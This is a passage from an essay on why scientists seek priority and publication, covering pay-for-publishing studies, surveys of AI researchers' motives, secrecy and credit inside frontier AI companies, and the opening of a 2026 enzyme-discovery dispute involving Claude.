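Frontier AI probably meets the first condition in part. Developers share some targets because they compete on many of the same published tests, but a new training method is not a known target the way an unsolved protein is. Coming second presumably hurts AI researchers too, although citations cannot measure the harm to those whose work is never made public. Extra time should help researchers test a system for faults, but it may help much less when they are waiting for a good idea.

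The projects also differ in size. About five people typically work on a protein structure, and a senior scientist can decide when it is ready. A frontier training run involves far more people and money, and executives decide when to start it and when to release the result, so an individual who wants credit may have little direct control over those dates. Work on a protein structure is more like the small experiments that come before a training run, in which a few researchers test an idea before asking for a large share of the lab's computers. The wish to be first could easily lead them to skip checks, and a flaw they missed might then be carried unnoticed into a much larger system.

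Haste would also be harder to detect in AI than in structural biology. AI developers report test scores, but AI has no equivalent of the archive's independent check on every structure, and a high capability score does not show that a team was careful.

In structural biology, teams that learned they had lost a race before finishing their own work took about 1.4 years longer than other losing teams. They tended to add further structures, write more about what the protein does and use the winner's model to help build their own. Hill and Stein found that these teams' papers received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners', so much of the effort still earned credit. All this depended on the winner publishing. If the winner kept its result secret, a team in a rival AI company, or behind a security partition in a joint project, might spend another year on a problem without knowing that somebody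 had solved it.

A comparable study of machine learning would need dated records of unpublished and abandoned projects, which companies generally keep private. A joint project would hold those records for all of its teams. Its managers could use them to check whether the most sought-after projects were getting the least testing, if they also agreed on a measure of quality that the teams could not adjust in their favor.

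## What scientists give up in pay in order to publish

Merton observed that scientists may be too embarrassed to admit that they want recognition, but their job choices offer evidence of it. If a scientist turns down a higher salary for a post that lets her publish, publishing must be worth something to her, and the difference in salary roughly measures how much.

Average salaries cannot show how much pay scientists give up in order to publish. *What's another year?*, a study of scientific careers, reports average pay for PhDs in science and engineering of $127,469 in for-profit companies and $99,500 on the academic tenure track, but the two groups contain different people doing different jobs. Even among similar jobs, the best researchers can often get both high pay and freedom to publish, so publishing can appear to cost nothing.

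In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) got around this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. Many young scientists have two or more offers to choose from. Suppose a biologist can earn $60,000 at a company that lets her publish or $72,000 at one that does not. Her ability is the same either way, so it cannot explain the gap. If the jobs are otherwise alike, the second company is paying an extra $12,000 to make up for the restriction. Labor economists call this extra pay a compensating differential.

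Employers may have their own reasons to allow publication, which complicates the comparison. A company whose scientists take part in open science may hear of new discoveries sooner and do better research, and its scientists may bargain for a share of the gain. In Stern's model, the pay at an open employer minus the pay at a closed one is

γ(φβ − α)

Here γ is the scientist's ability, β the employer's gain from openness, φ the share of that gain the scientist captures, and α the value she herself puts on openness. A negative result means that she values openness itself more than her share of the gain. The discount is then smaller than the value she puts on openness, unless her share is zero.

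### Biologists with several job offers

Stern surveyed 107 biologists in 1998 and 1999, many of them finishing postdoctoral posts. He focused on the 66 with more than one research job offer. They held 166 offers from companies, government labs, medical centers and universities, with an average salary of about $62,000. The table shows his main estimates as percentages.

| Comparison | Pay where publishing is allowed | Approximate 95% range |
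|---|---|---|
| Between different people | 3% higher | 28% lower to 47% higher |
| Between offers to the same person | 24% lower | 38% to 5% lower |
| Same person, adjusting for type of employer and other terms | 16% lower | 31% lower to 2% higher |
| Same person, nonacademic offers only, with the same adjustments | 13% lower | 26% lower to 2% higher |

The discount appears only when Stern compares offers made to the same person, which suggests that more able biologists were getting both better pay and more freedom. The ranges are wide because the estimates depend on about ten offers that did not allow publication. Biologists reported that the other 91 percent of their offers allowed it.

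Stern published a revised version in 2004. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes for economics students at MIT, reports its pay discount as about 20 percent. Williams adds that the offers biologists accepted resembled those they rejected, and that people with several offers had received much the same kinds of offers as people with one. But she points out that Stern's results do not rule out career motives. A young biologist may accept lower pay now because publications will help her get a better job later, in which case she may care little about recognition for its own sake.

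It is also unclear how much of the discount was for publishing. Employers that let biologists continue their research projects paid about 22 percent less, before adjustments for the other terms and the type of employer. When Stern included the freedoms in one equation, continuing a project had a clearer effect on pay than permission to publish. A biologist who accepts a lower salary to keep working on her own question may simply be curious about the answer.

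Williams describes a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein in which scientists will work for less if they can choose their own approach, but may choose one that does nothing for the product. If a drug would be worth $10 billion after passing ten stages of research, each with an even chance of success, the project is worth about $10 million at the start and $5 billion before the last stage. Saving on wages therefore matters early on, but by the last stage it is far more important to keep everyone on the task. By the same reasoning, a joint AI project might give people running small exploratory experiments considerable freedom, and pay more to those it directs to work on a large training run.

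### How widely scientists differ

Stern's discount is a market price, so we can't infer much from it about what any particular scientist would demand. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for industry research posts that differed only in the opportunity to publish. The difference between a person's answers for a post that allowed publishing and one that didn't is the extra pay that person wants for not publishing. The weakness of this method is that the jobs were hypothetical, so respondents lost nothing by naming a high salary.

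The same economists reported a survey of more than 1,900 PhD candidates in science and engineering. Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015) puts the median value of being allowed to publish at 18 percent of salary, close to Stern's figure from real offers, but 24 percent of the candidates put no value on it. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) found that some candidates would not give up publishing at virtually any price, while more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. In the life-science survey, some seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

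Candidates who wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society asked for more money to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money asked for less. Candidates who had trained at top institutions or thought themselves especially able also asked for more to give it up. They expected higher salaries even where they could publish, so an employer that allows publishing still has to pay more to hire them.

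For a secret lab, the variation in how much pay scientists would give up to publish matters more than the median. If the lab offered 18 percent above the going rate, about half of the candidates would still turn it down, other things being equal. The most able candidates would probably turn it down more often than the rest.

### Who would work in a closed lab

Some evidence suggests that scientists already sort themselves in this way. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry to academia had a weaker taste for science. They cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in the later stages of work that turn research into products. In a preliminary check, Stern found that the biologists in his sample who commanded higher salaries were somewhat more likely to accept a job that allowed publishing (a correlation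 of 0.24).

A closed lab could therefore recruit people who do not mind secrecy, perhaps without paying much extra. It would have fewer arguments over papers, but its staff would be weaker. Sauermann and Roach think firms are unlikely to attract top scientists without offering them the chance to publish.

A lab that recruited people with little interest in publishing would face less demand to publish, but it could still have many people who want to move quickly. Those who care about resources may press for more computing power. Those who like downstream work will want to see the system finished and in use, and those who came for the money may chase a bonus for the next advance.

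A merger would also start with existing staff. Researchers at AI companies that restrict publication have presumably accepted some secrecy already, so tighter rules might bother them less than they would a university professor. But they may have accepted it in return for high salaries and company shares. If a joint project removed the shares and kept the secrecy, many would have reason to reconsider.

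How researchers reacted would depend on why they wanted to publish. A researcher who publishes to impress other employers has less reason to do so once a single lab employs everyone in the field, unless she plans to leave it. One who wants her peers' respect might settle for internal credit if enough of those peers had joined the lab too. Neither a single employer nor internal credit would offer much to a researcher who believes that knowledge should be open.

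### Publishing as a way to recruit

Companies have taken some account of these preferences. *The field factor*, a 2026 paper on industrial research, lists attracting and keeping scientific talent among the reasons firms publish, and notes that industry publishing is especially prominent in computer science and AI. It also lists gaining access to outside knowledge and improving the firm's reputation, so a company's willingness to publish is weak evidence that its staff insist on it. Sauermann and Roach suggest that some firms may even want papers more than their scientists do.

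Stern estimated how much a company could gain from cheaper recruitment. Earlier research had found that drug companies with strong incentives to publish were about 40 percent more productive in research, apparently because they were in touch with outside science. If those companies also paid scientists 20 percent less, and salaries made up two thirds of their research budgets, they could employ nearly 15 percent more scientists for the same money. That alone would account for more than a third of the apparent gain in productivity. A lab that banned publication would lose this saving.

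In frontier AI the saving would be a smaller part of the budget, because computing costs so much. Suppose a joint project employed 1,000 researchers at $1 million a year each and paid them all an extra 18 percent for secrecy. The salary is a round number, not an estimate of what any company pays. The bonus would cost $180 million a year. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that a single leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion by 2028, so governments that could afford the computers could also afford the bonus.

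A percentage measured among young scientists may not apply to people with AI salaries. A fifth of the average offer in Stern's sample was about $12,000. If the amount scientists will give up to publish is roughly fixed, even several times that sum would matter little to a researcher earning $1 million. But Stern's model assumes that abler scientists value openness more, so the amount should grow with pay. A rich researcher might also have little use for another $180,000 and still care a great deal about being known for a discovery. Stern studied biologists in the late 1990s, and Sauermann and Roach surveyed people who were about to look for jobs, so their results can't establish how much senior AI researchers would give up to publish.

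### Calling researchers home

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier AI together. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, call these countries "bridge powers", meaning that they have considerable talent and computing power but cannot individually keep up with the United States and China. The group argues that the partnership could "call home" a large proportion, or even a majority, of leading researchers by offering substantial salaries, an inspiring vision and the chance to work on important questions under collective governance.

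To support the claim, Abecassis and colleagues looked at the 100 most-cited researchers who list machine learning as a field on Google Scholar. They found that 87 either came from a country other than the United States and China or worked in one in October 2025. We can infer little from this about who would move, because a Canadian who has spent thirty years in California would count toward the 87, as would an American who already works in Paris. The most-cited researchers also tend to be people with long publication records, who may not be the ones now making unpublished advances at frontier companies.

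Stern's results support the idea that researchers will accept less money for a job they like better, but the difficulty is how much less. If a company paid $1 million and the partnership offered $800,000, a researcher would give up about the same proportion of pay as biologists did for scientific freedom. At $300,000, the researcher would give up 70 percent. Abecassis and colleagues promise "substantial salaries" but give no figure. The partnership would also have to compete for staff with the American companies, because it would leave them in business. MacAskill's monopoly would face less of this competition.

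They do give a reason to think money is not enough. They argue that Meta had abundant computing power and data but seems to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. If top researchers mainly want to work with each other, the first few would be the hardest to recruit, and each would make the next easier to recruit. The partnership's plan for a few core facilities could help with this recruitment.

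An inspiring vision might also replace some of what researchers get from publishing. Sauermann and Roach found that people who wanted to contribute to society put a higher price on publication, presumably because papers are a way to contribute. If the partnership persuaded them that keeping a dangerous technique secret did more good than publishing it, they might accept the restriction without much extra pay. Otherwise, its most idealistic recruits could be among the first to object. Neither Stern nor Sauermann and Roach measured how much pay people would give up for a mission or to return to their own country.

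People who publish mainly for recognition would need a different offer. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that the partnership could regularly share research findings among its members, but they note that frontier AI relies mainly on trade secrets, and they do not promise researchers the right to publish. Sharing among members would give a discovery a wider audience than a single company can, but it would leave out researchers at the American companies, who may be the people a returning scientist most wants to impress.

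## What AI researchers say about their motives

The studies of pay and publishing don't show what the people who build frontier AI want. Several groups have surveyed or interviewed AI researchers since 2024, but they asked mainly about AI's risks and prospects, and few of the people they reached work at a frontier company. A journalist's private conversations bear more directly on motive.

### The reasons lab researchers give

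Jasmine Sun, who writes about the culture of Silicon Valley, asked researchers at frontier AI companies why they were building AI. She spoke with each of them off the record for about an hour. Some were friends or acquaintances, and others were strangers. In 2026 she described the conversations to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Most of the AI workers she knows expect AI to displace huge numbers of jobs within a few years, and it is not unusual for lab researchers to see roughly a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone.

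The most common answer was hope. These researchers think AI will cure diseases and make goods so cheap that nobody has to do demeaning work, and they are willing to accept some years of disruption to get there.

Many also believed that somebody would build the technology anyway. Worried researchers at Anthropic might reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on if Anthropic stopped. They may add that they can at least make the result safer by taking part. Somebody who joined a company for that reason would still have work to do in a joint project, and might well prefer working there.

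The next reason was a financial stake. If AI makes most labor worthless, people who own shares in an AI company will keep some economic power, while others may fall into what the industry half-jokingly calls the "permanent underclass". A PhD student at Berkeley told Sun that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and take jobs at AI labs, and had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get hired. For these students, publishing is partly a way into a well-paid job, the same career motive that made Stern's pay discount hard to interpret. Wanting a stake gives people a reason to join a company quickly, but it is less clear whether it makes them want AI sooner, since someone who fears for their livelihood after AI arrives gains little if it arrives early.

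A few people did not much care whether humans stay in charge. One told Sun he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun heard these views from influential figures in the wider AI community and doubts that the views are common inside the labs. Even a few people who hold them could matter in a joint project if they had senior posts, because they would have little reason to accept a delay meant to keep humans in control.

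Nobody in Sun's account says that they want to be famous or to get there first. This may be partly because she asked people to justify building something they thought dangerous, and a wish for fame would be a poor defense. But they did admit to wanting money, which is not very flattering either, so the omission is some evidence that fame and priority were not among their motives. Still, a researcher can present the wish for money as concern for their children's future, and wanting to beat a colleague is harder to excuse.

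Sun does not say how many researchers she spoke to, and nobody else can check what they told her. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wondered whether some of the talk was posturing. Sun agreed that people exaggerate, and said that most do not literally believe in a permanent underclass. She takes the idea seriously because it led young workers she knows to choose jobs at AI labs. Those choices are better evidence than the jokes, though they support the financial motive more than the others.

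### The pull of discovery

A remark by Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, gives a reason to doubt the usual justifications researchers offer for their work. Raffi Khatchadourian reported it in a 2015 *New Yorker* article about the philosopher Nick Bostrom. After Hinton said that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people, Bostrom asked why he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

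This is a single sentence from Hinton, more than ten years old, and he has since become one of the most prominent people warning about AI. It is still useful because he distinguished the arguments researchers usually give from his own motive. Some of the people who told Sun about curing disease may have been giving her the usual arguments.

Hinton's remark could reflect curiosity, the wish to be known for a discovery, or the pleasure of working something out, so we cannot tell from it whether he wanted credit. Someone who enjoys the work would be sorry to see another team finish it, even if they did not care whose name went on the paper.

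The early history of DeepMind, the London company now owned by Google, suggests that money was not always a strong attraction. Sun, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of cofounder Demis Hassabis, says that in about 2010 the founders had no business plan, refused to sell products and could not persuade venture capitalists to invest. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund eventually backed them because he thought AGI was possible and would be wonderful to see. Scientists who joined DeepMind then were probably not looking for a safe route to wealth, but people who join frontier companies today may be. The founders' motives are therefore a poor guide to those of later staff.

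### Surveys of the wider field

Large surveys can show how common an opinion is, which Sun's conversations cannot. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe a survey that they believe is the largest of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024 the team, based at University College London (UCL), emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online. About 7.6 percent started the survey and 5.3 percent finished it, and the team analyzed 4,260 replies. Of the respondents, 77 percent worked in universities or research organizations. The other 23 percent, nearly 1,000 people, worked in industry or government, but the paper does not say how many were at frontier companies. The team did not invite people who never post papers, who may include some staff at secretive companies.

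The survey result most relevant to motive is that about half of the respondents (51 percent) agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24 percent disagreed. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first report on the survey, lists a sense of technological inevitability among its main findings. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

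This fits the reasoning that Sun heard, but it does not show that one belief causes the other. People who are enthusiastic about AI may both want it soon and expect it to succeed. "Inevitable" is also vague. The question gave no definition of AGI and, as Tech Brew (2025) pointed out, no date. A professor who expects AGI in 2090 could agree with the statement without feeling pressure to hurry.

The survey does support Sun's impression that AI researchers hope for great benefits. Tech Brew reports that 54 percent saw more benefits than risks, 33 percent thought them about equal, and 9 percent saw more risks. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing worried respondents most about AI, only 1 percent of answers concerned progress slowing or stopping. The team sorted the answers into roughly 50 categories, and none of them was being scooped. This is weak evidence against ambition as a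 motive, because people asked about the dangers of AI have no obvious reason to mention their own careers.

Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects. Yet nearly a quarter of the answers about worries concerned how other people might use AI. O'Donovan and colleagues see some signs of a division of moral labor, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. A researcher who thinks this way can pursue a new capability and leave the consequences to others, whether the motive is credit, money or curiosity.

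The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a professional society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Two thirds said they were mainly affiliated with a university, and 19 percent, or about 90 people, with a corporate research lab. About a fifth were students. In the survey's best-known result, quoted by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 percent prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23 percent prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

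Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly more than 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered those on robots and other AI with a body, so the 77 percent may describe far fewer than 475 people. Putting safety ahead of AGI would also have required little sacrifice from many of them, since 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. A question about what the field should do is also a poor test of what drives the person answering it. An ambitious scientist could sincerely put safety ahead of AGI and still want to be the first to publish a new safety method.

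The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70 percent of the respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms exist, while 82 percent thought that any AGI built by a private company should be under public control. Someone who held both views might be comfortable working for a joint project but object if its directors ordered a pause. These results don't show why respondents opposed a pause.

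### Labs and universities

Sun argues that individual researchers' beliefs matter because so few people build frontier AI. If she is right, averages across thousands of university staff could miss the people whose motives matter most. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed some of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers to discuss AI systems that could take over AI research, and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left one, and nine were at universities. They found participants through papers and workshops on the subject, personal contacts and recommendations from earlier participants, so people with strong views on the subject are probably overrepresented. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts.

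The lab staff said they regularly talked with colleagues about AI that improves itself, and their leaders encouraged these discussions. University researchers described a culture of skepticism. One PhD student said anyone who raised such ideas there risked ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics avoided the subject because they feared losing funding.

One explanation is that lab staff see progress close up. A former lab researcher said that people inside had watched one argument after another against rapid progress turn out to be wrong. But the interviews suggest that reputation also affects what people are willing to say. University researchers may protect their reputations by doubting that AGI is near, while lab researchers may protect theirs by taking the prospect seriously. Belief in AI's importance and the wish for respect are therefore hard to separate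 entirely as motives.

Participants at the labs also said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join frontier companies. Their belief alone would make them want to move fast. It could also strengthen any wish for credit, since discovering AGI would matter far more to someone who expects it to transform the world than to someone who expects useful software. A merger that combined the companies' staff would put many of these believers in one place, away from the skeptics in universities. The combined staff might then resist a request to slow down more than the surveys of the whole field suggest.

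The clearest remark about winning came from a startup founder, who said that the labs "need to and want to win against each other". The founder was explaining why companies would release their best models instead of keeping them for internal use. Holding a model back is expensive, and the labs must show investors that revenue is growing. This describes commercial rivalry between companies, which a merger could end. The founder did not work at a frontier company and did not say whether individual researchers want to win.

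Field and colleagues also mention that a culture of boasting about capabilities, along with leaks by insiders, could make advances public even if companies tried to keep them secret. This is the closest their participants come to describing a wish for credit. People who boast presumably want to impress somebody, and a joint project that gave only internal credit might find it hard to keep them quiet. But the paper gives boasting a single line and does not say who was doing it. Some participants noted that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate, because they answer to investors rather than to reviewers, so the boasting may come from executives trying to raise money rather than from engineers who want to impress their friends.

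Access to computers is another reason to join a company. Francesca Rossi, then president of AAAI, writes in her introduction to the society's report that more AI researchers now work in corporate settings, where the necessary hardware is easier to get. Curious and ambitious researchers both need large computers for frontier work, so a move from a university to a company does not show which motive a researcher has. A joint project that controlled all of the largest training runs would attract both groups.

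Motives may also vary between countries, which would matter in an international project. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies mostly want to make money from applications and think little about AI taking over the world. Field and colleagues treat such comparisons as speculative because few of their participants came from outside the United States.

The automation of AI research could affect scientists' wish to be first. Six of the interviews raised concerns about people losing their jobs or their relevance, and one professor said that companies would no longer need so many researchers. A scientist who expects machines to make the important discoveries within a few years has limited time left to make one. That could be a strong reason to hurry, and it would remain after labs merged, because the scientist would be competing with their own AI system. Field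 and colleagues do not report that anyone drew this conclusion. About 15 participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate, so people known for their ideas might feel this pressure later than people known for building things.

### What the answers leave out

None of the results above came from a question about wanting to be first. Field and colleagues opened each interview by asking, "What is your motivation?", but their paper does not report the answers. Their other questions concerned how AI might speed up AI research, how companies would use it and what governments should do. An earlier survey of 524 authors at leading machine-learning conferences, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, covered their views on those two subjects. These sources therefore don't show that AI researchers care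 little about priority, or that the wish for credit drives frontier AI.

AI researchers might not answer candidly even when asked directly about their motives. Merton wrote about scientists who are embarrassed to want recognition, and his point applies to AI researchers too, although it is unclear how strongly. Startup founders boast more freely than professors, and frontier companies employ people from both cultures.

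Sun observes that reputation affects how people behave, although the researchers do not mention it when explaining their motives. In the startup world, she says, "doomer" has become an insult for anyone who wants to slow AI down, and young people can gain status by being seen as serious builders. She worries that this steers talented people away from safety work. She adds that the insult carries less weight in the AI labs, which employ many people who are worried about AI, and that researchers hold technical safety research in high regard, partly because eminent scientists such as Hinton support it. If Sun is right, the wish for respect does not always push people toward speed. The leaders of a joint project could use it to draw good people into safety testing by giving the best testers the kind of recognition that now goes to those who build the largest models.

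Rossi notes that AI researchers now widely accept releasing papers before peer review. Merton would have recognized this as a way to stake a claim early. The practice is consistent with a race for credit but doesn't prove one, because it also lets other people use a result sooner in a field where a paper can be out of date within months.

### A question that would isolate credit

To separate credit from the other motives, a survey would have to change who gets the credit and keep everything else the same. Suppose researchers at frontier companies were asked whether they would support a pause in the following situation. They work in a joint project, and their team is three months from a major result. The directors want to stop all work on it for six months to run safety tests. Nobody outside the project can reach the result in the meantime. Everyone keeps the same pay, job and computing time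 whatever happens, and everyone in the project can read a full account of the result once it is finished.

Each person would read one of four endings, chosen at random:

| Version | Who finishes the work after the pause | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | Your team | Your team, in public |
| Internal credit | Your team | Your team, inside the project only |
| Credit without the work | Another team | Your team, in public |
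| No part in it | Another team | The other team, in public |

Someone who wants AI to save lives should dislike the six-month delay equally in all four versions. Someone who only wants to know the answer gets it on the same day in each. Pay and outside competition are also the same in each version, so neither money nor the fear that someone else will build it should produce a difference between versions.

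If the wish for credit affects support for the pause, support should be lower among people who had no part in the result than among those who got credit without doing the work. Another team finishes in both cases, so only the name on the discovery differs. If 70 percent supported the pause when their team got the credit and 50 percent when it did not, concern for credit would account for 20 points of support. Comparing full credit with credit without the work would show how much people value finishing the job themselves, the part of Hinton's "prospect of discovery" unrelated to fame. Comparing full credit with internal credit would show whether recognition by colleagues is enough.

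Public credit can also lead to better job offers, so some people might want it for the money. Another version could keep the discoverer's name secret until after they retire. Support for the pause in that version would also indicate how much researchers value deferred credit.

Because each person sees only one ending, nobody has to admit to vanity, or even notice that the survey is about it. Hill and Stein used the same approach in their experiment with structural biologists, varying the chance of a rival. The main difficulty would be finding enough people. Reliably detecting a difference of 20 points would take about 90 respondents per version, or about 370 in all. That is more than thirty times the 11 current and former lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed. Respondents' employers would have to let them take part, and respondents would need to trust that no manager could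 see their answers.

Because the story would still be imaginary, people may show more patience than they would with a real result three months away. A company could run a more realistic test during an actual pause by registering the unfinished work of some randomly chosen teams and promising them credit no matter who completed it. It could then see whether those teams asked for fewer exemptions from the pause than the rest.

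## Publication and credit inside AI companies

An AI researcher can become publicly known for a discovery only if her employer lets her describe it. In the 2010s, AI companies let their staff publish a great deal, which helped them hire scientists who would accept lower pay in exchange for being able to publish. Frontier companies now keep many of their methods secret, so their researchers have to earn recognition in other ways.

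### From open papers to withheld methods

According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. It made the code and weights of its first large language model, GPT-1, freely available. Google was open too, and in 2017 a team there published the transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all of today's language models, including OpenAI's.

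By March 2023 OpenAI had changed course. Its technical report on GPT-4 gave test scores but left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. An outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered, because both favored withholding the same details.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces part of that report, adds that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

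One current researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today. A former researcher, also quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, said the company now cared more about products and less about publishing results for the public good. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to research. The critics were anonymous, and people with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from their comments how many papers DeepMind delayed.

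A rival can publish during a six-month wait. The scientist in the earlier worked example discounts later credit by 0.1 a year and faces a rival who publishes at a rate of 0.5 a year. Even without the rival, waiting six months would reduce the credit she expects by about 5 percent. If the rival has not yet published when the wait begins, the risk of being scooped raises the loss to about 9 percent when whoever publishes second gets 79 percent of the credit, and to 26 percent when they get none. A researcher whose paper DeepMind blocks permanently loses all the public credit unless she can publish the idea elsewhere.

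The rules also changed DeepMind as a workplace. A former engineer quoted in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) said that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and was "suddenly" asked to build products for Google. Some of these people left, although Nolan's interviewees blamed several things besides the publication rules. Her August 2026 article mentions no relaxation of the rules.

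The 2026 publication rules for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are harder to determine because companies seldom announce them. OpenAI and Google have released some open-weight models but keep their main models closed. Anthropic publishes test results and biology findings on its own website. The frontier companies seem to be most secretive about how to train a stronger model, which is also the work an ambitious AI researcher would most want credit for.

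### Counting industry papers

Publication records also show a modest decline in industry involvement. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined empirical papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author grew overall during the decade but has fallen notably since peaking between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the percentage of AI papers with industry funding has declined by 14 percent since 2020.

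Neither figure directly measures secrecy at frontier companies. The industry share can fall because universities publish more, and most companies that send papers to conferences are not building frontier AI. The conference data also stop in 2024, before the DeepMind embargo became public. A count of papers also misses the kind of secrecy in the GPT-4 report, a long document that omits the method.

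The papers companies release still attract attention. About 12 percent of industry-funded papers have high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. Documentation in industry papers has also improved relative to academic papers since earlier in the decade. Companies may be releasing fewer papers but choosing ones they don't mind explaining fully. If so, researchers who get permission to publish can still benefit greatly, and that permission has become worth competing for.

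### What researchers get instead of papers

The contributor list at the end of a model report is now the closest thing to an author list. OpenAI asked readers to cite the GPT-4 report under the company's name, and grouped several hundred contributors by the part of the project they had worked on, such as pretraining, vision or deployment. Some have titles, including "overall lead", "uptime and stability lead" and "hardware correctness lead", and one group's job was "training run babysitting". The list shows who kept the computers running, but readers can't tell who had the ideas that made the model better, because OpenAI did not disclose those ideas.

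Google's first Gemini report, also from 2023, defined its roles more formally. A lead was responsible for a sub-team throughout the project, a core contributor had a significant impact throughout, and a contributor was involved for part of it. Within each role, Google listed the names in random order and said the order meant nothing. The 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 had more than 3,000 authors. Although people in most sciences compete for the first places in an author list, somebody had arranged the first few dozen names so that their initials spelled out a joke about the model.

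Other rewards also go more to the company or the model than to a person. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) says that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, have become "a source of competition across AI developers". A benchmark record belongs to a model that hundreds of people built. The same post introduces its author as "Brianna", a researcher on the discovery team. Executives choose the few researchers who appear in launch videos.

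Outsiders could tell roughly what the holder of Google's title "Gemini co-lead" had done, whereas "member of technical staff", a common title at OpenAI and Anthropic, could describe a new graduate or one of the best researchers in the field. A larger share of the company's computing power is probably more useful to a researcher than a title, since it helps produce the next result. Recognition can then lead to more recognition, which is known as the Matthew effect. Its strength here is unknown because companies rarely disclose how they divide computing power among their staff.

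The remaining substitute is reputation among peers. Nolan describes a relatively small group of people with the experience to train and improve frontier models. In such a group, colleagues know who solved a problem even if no document records it, and they still know it when they change employers. For a researcher who mainly wants the respect of the best people in the field, this could be quite a good replacement for a paper, and a merger without security partitions would preserve it.

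### Credit for restraint

Safety work earns some of this credit. GPT-4's contributor list includes people who trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and people who tested it for harmful abilities. According to Field and colleagues, OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing the model, and the staff who did that work could point to their names on the list.

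But they got their names in the report because OpenAI released the model. If they had found a flaw serious enough to stop the release, there would probably have been no report to name them. A benchmark record also requires a model to test, and companies don't hold launch events for training runs they cancelled. These rewards encourage people to make a new system safe enough to release, but they do very little for someone who correctly argues that nobody should build it yet.

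DeepMind's review may have made this worse. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times the lab had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. If that is accurate, a researcher who finds a fault in Gemini may be unable to publish the finding, while a colleague who improves Gemini is still listed as a contributor. Withholding such work also weakens one benefit that Hadshar and Davidson saw in competition, that rivals would examine each other's systems for faults.

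A joint project could correct some of this by publishing a contributor list for each model it delayed or abandoned, naming whoever found the problem. Testers would then have some reason to exaggerate faults, so another team would have to confirm each one and would need credit too. But the governments behind the project might be as reluctant as any company to publicize an expensive failure.

### A dispute over an enzyme

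In September 2026 a priority dispute broke out over a discovery that Anthropic attributed to its AI model, Claude. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* describes how Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude, working in parallel for 21 hours, identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes, examined about 3,500 more closely, and picked the 20 most promising. One copy noticed a long array of repeated DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. It measured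 the repeats, searched the literature for earlier descriptions, and passed the case to the scientists, who did the laboratory experiments. Anthropic named the system ART.

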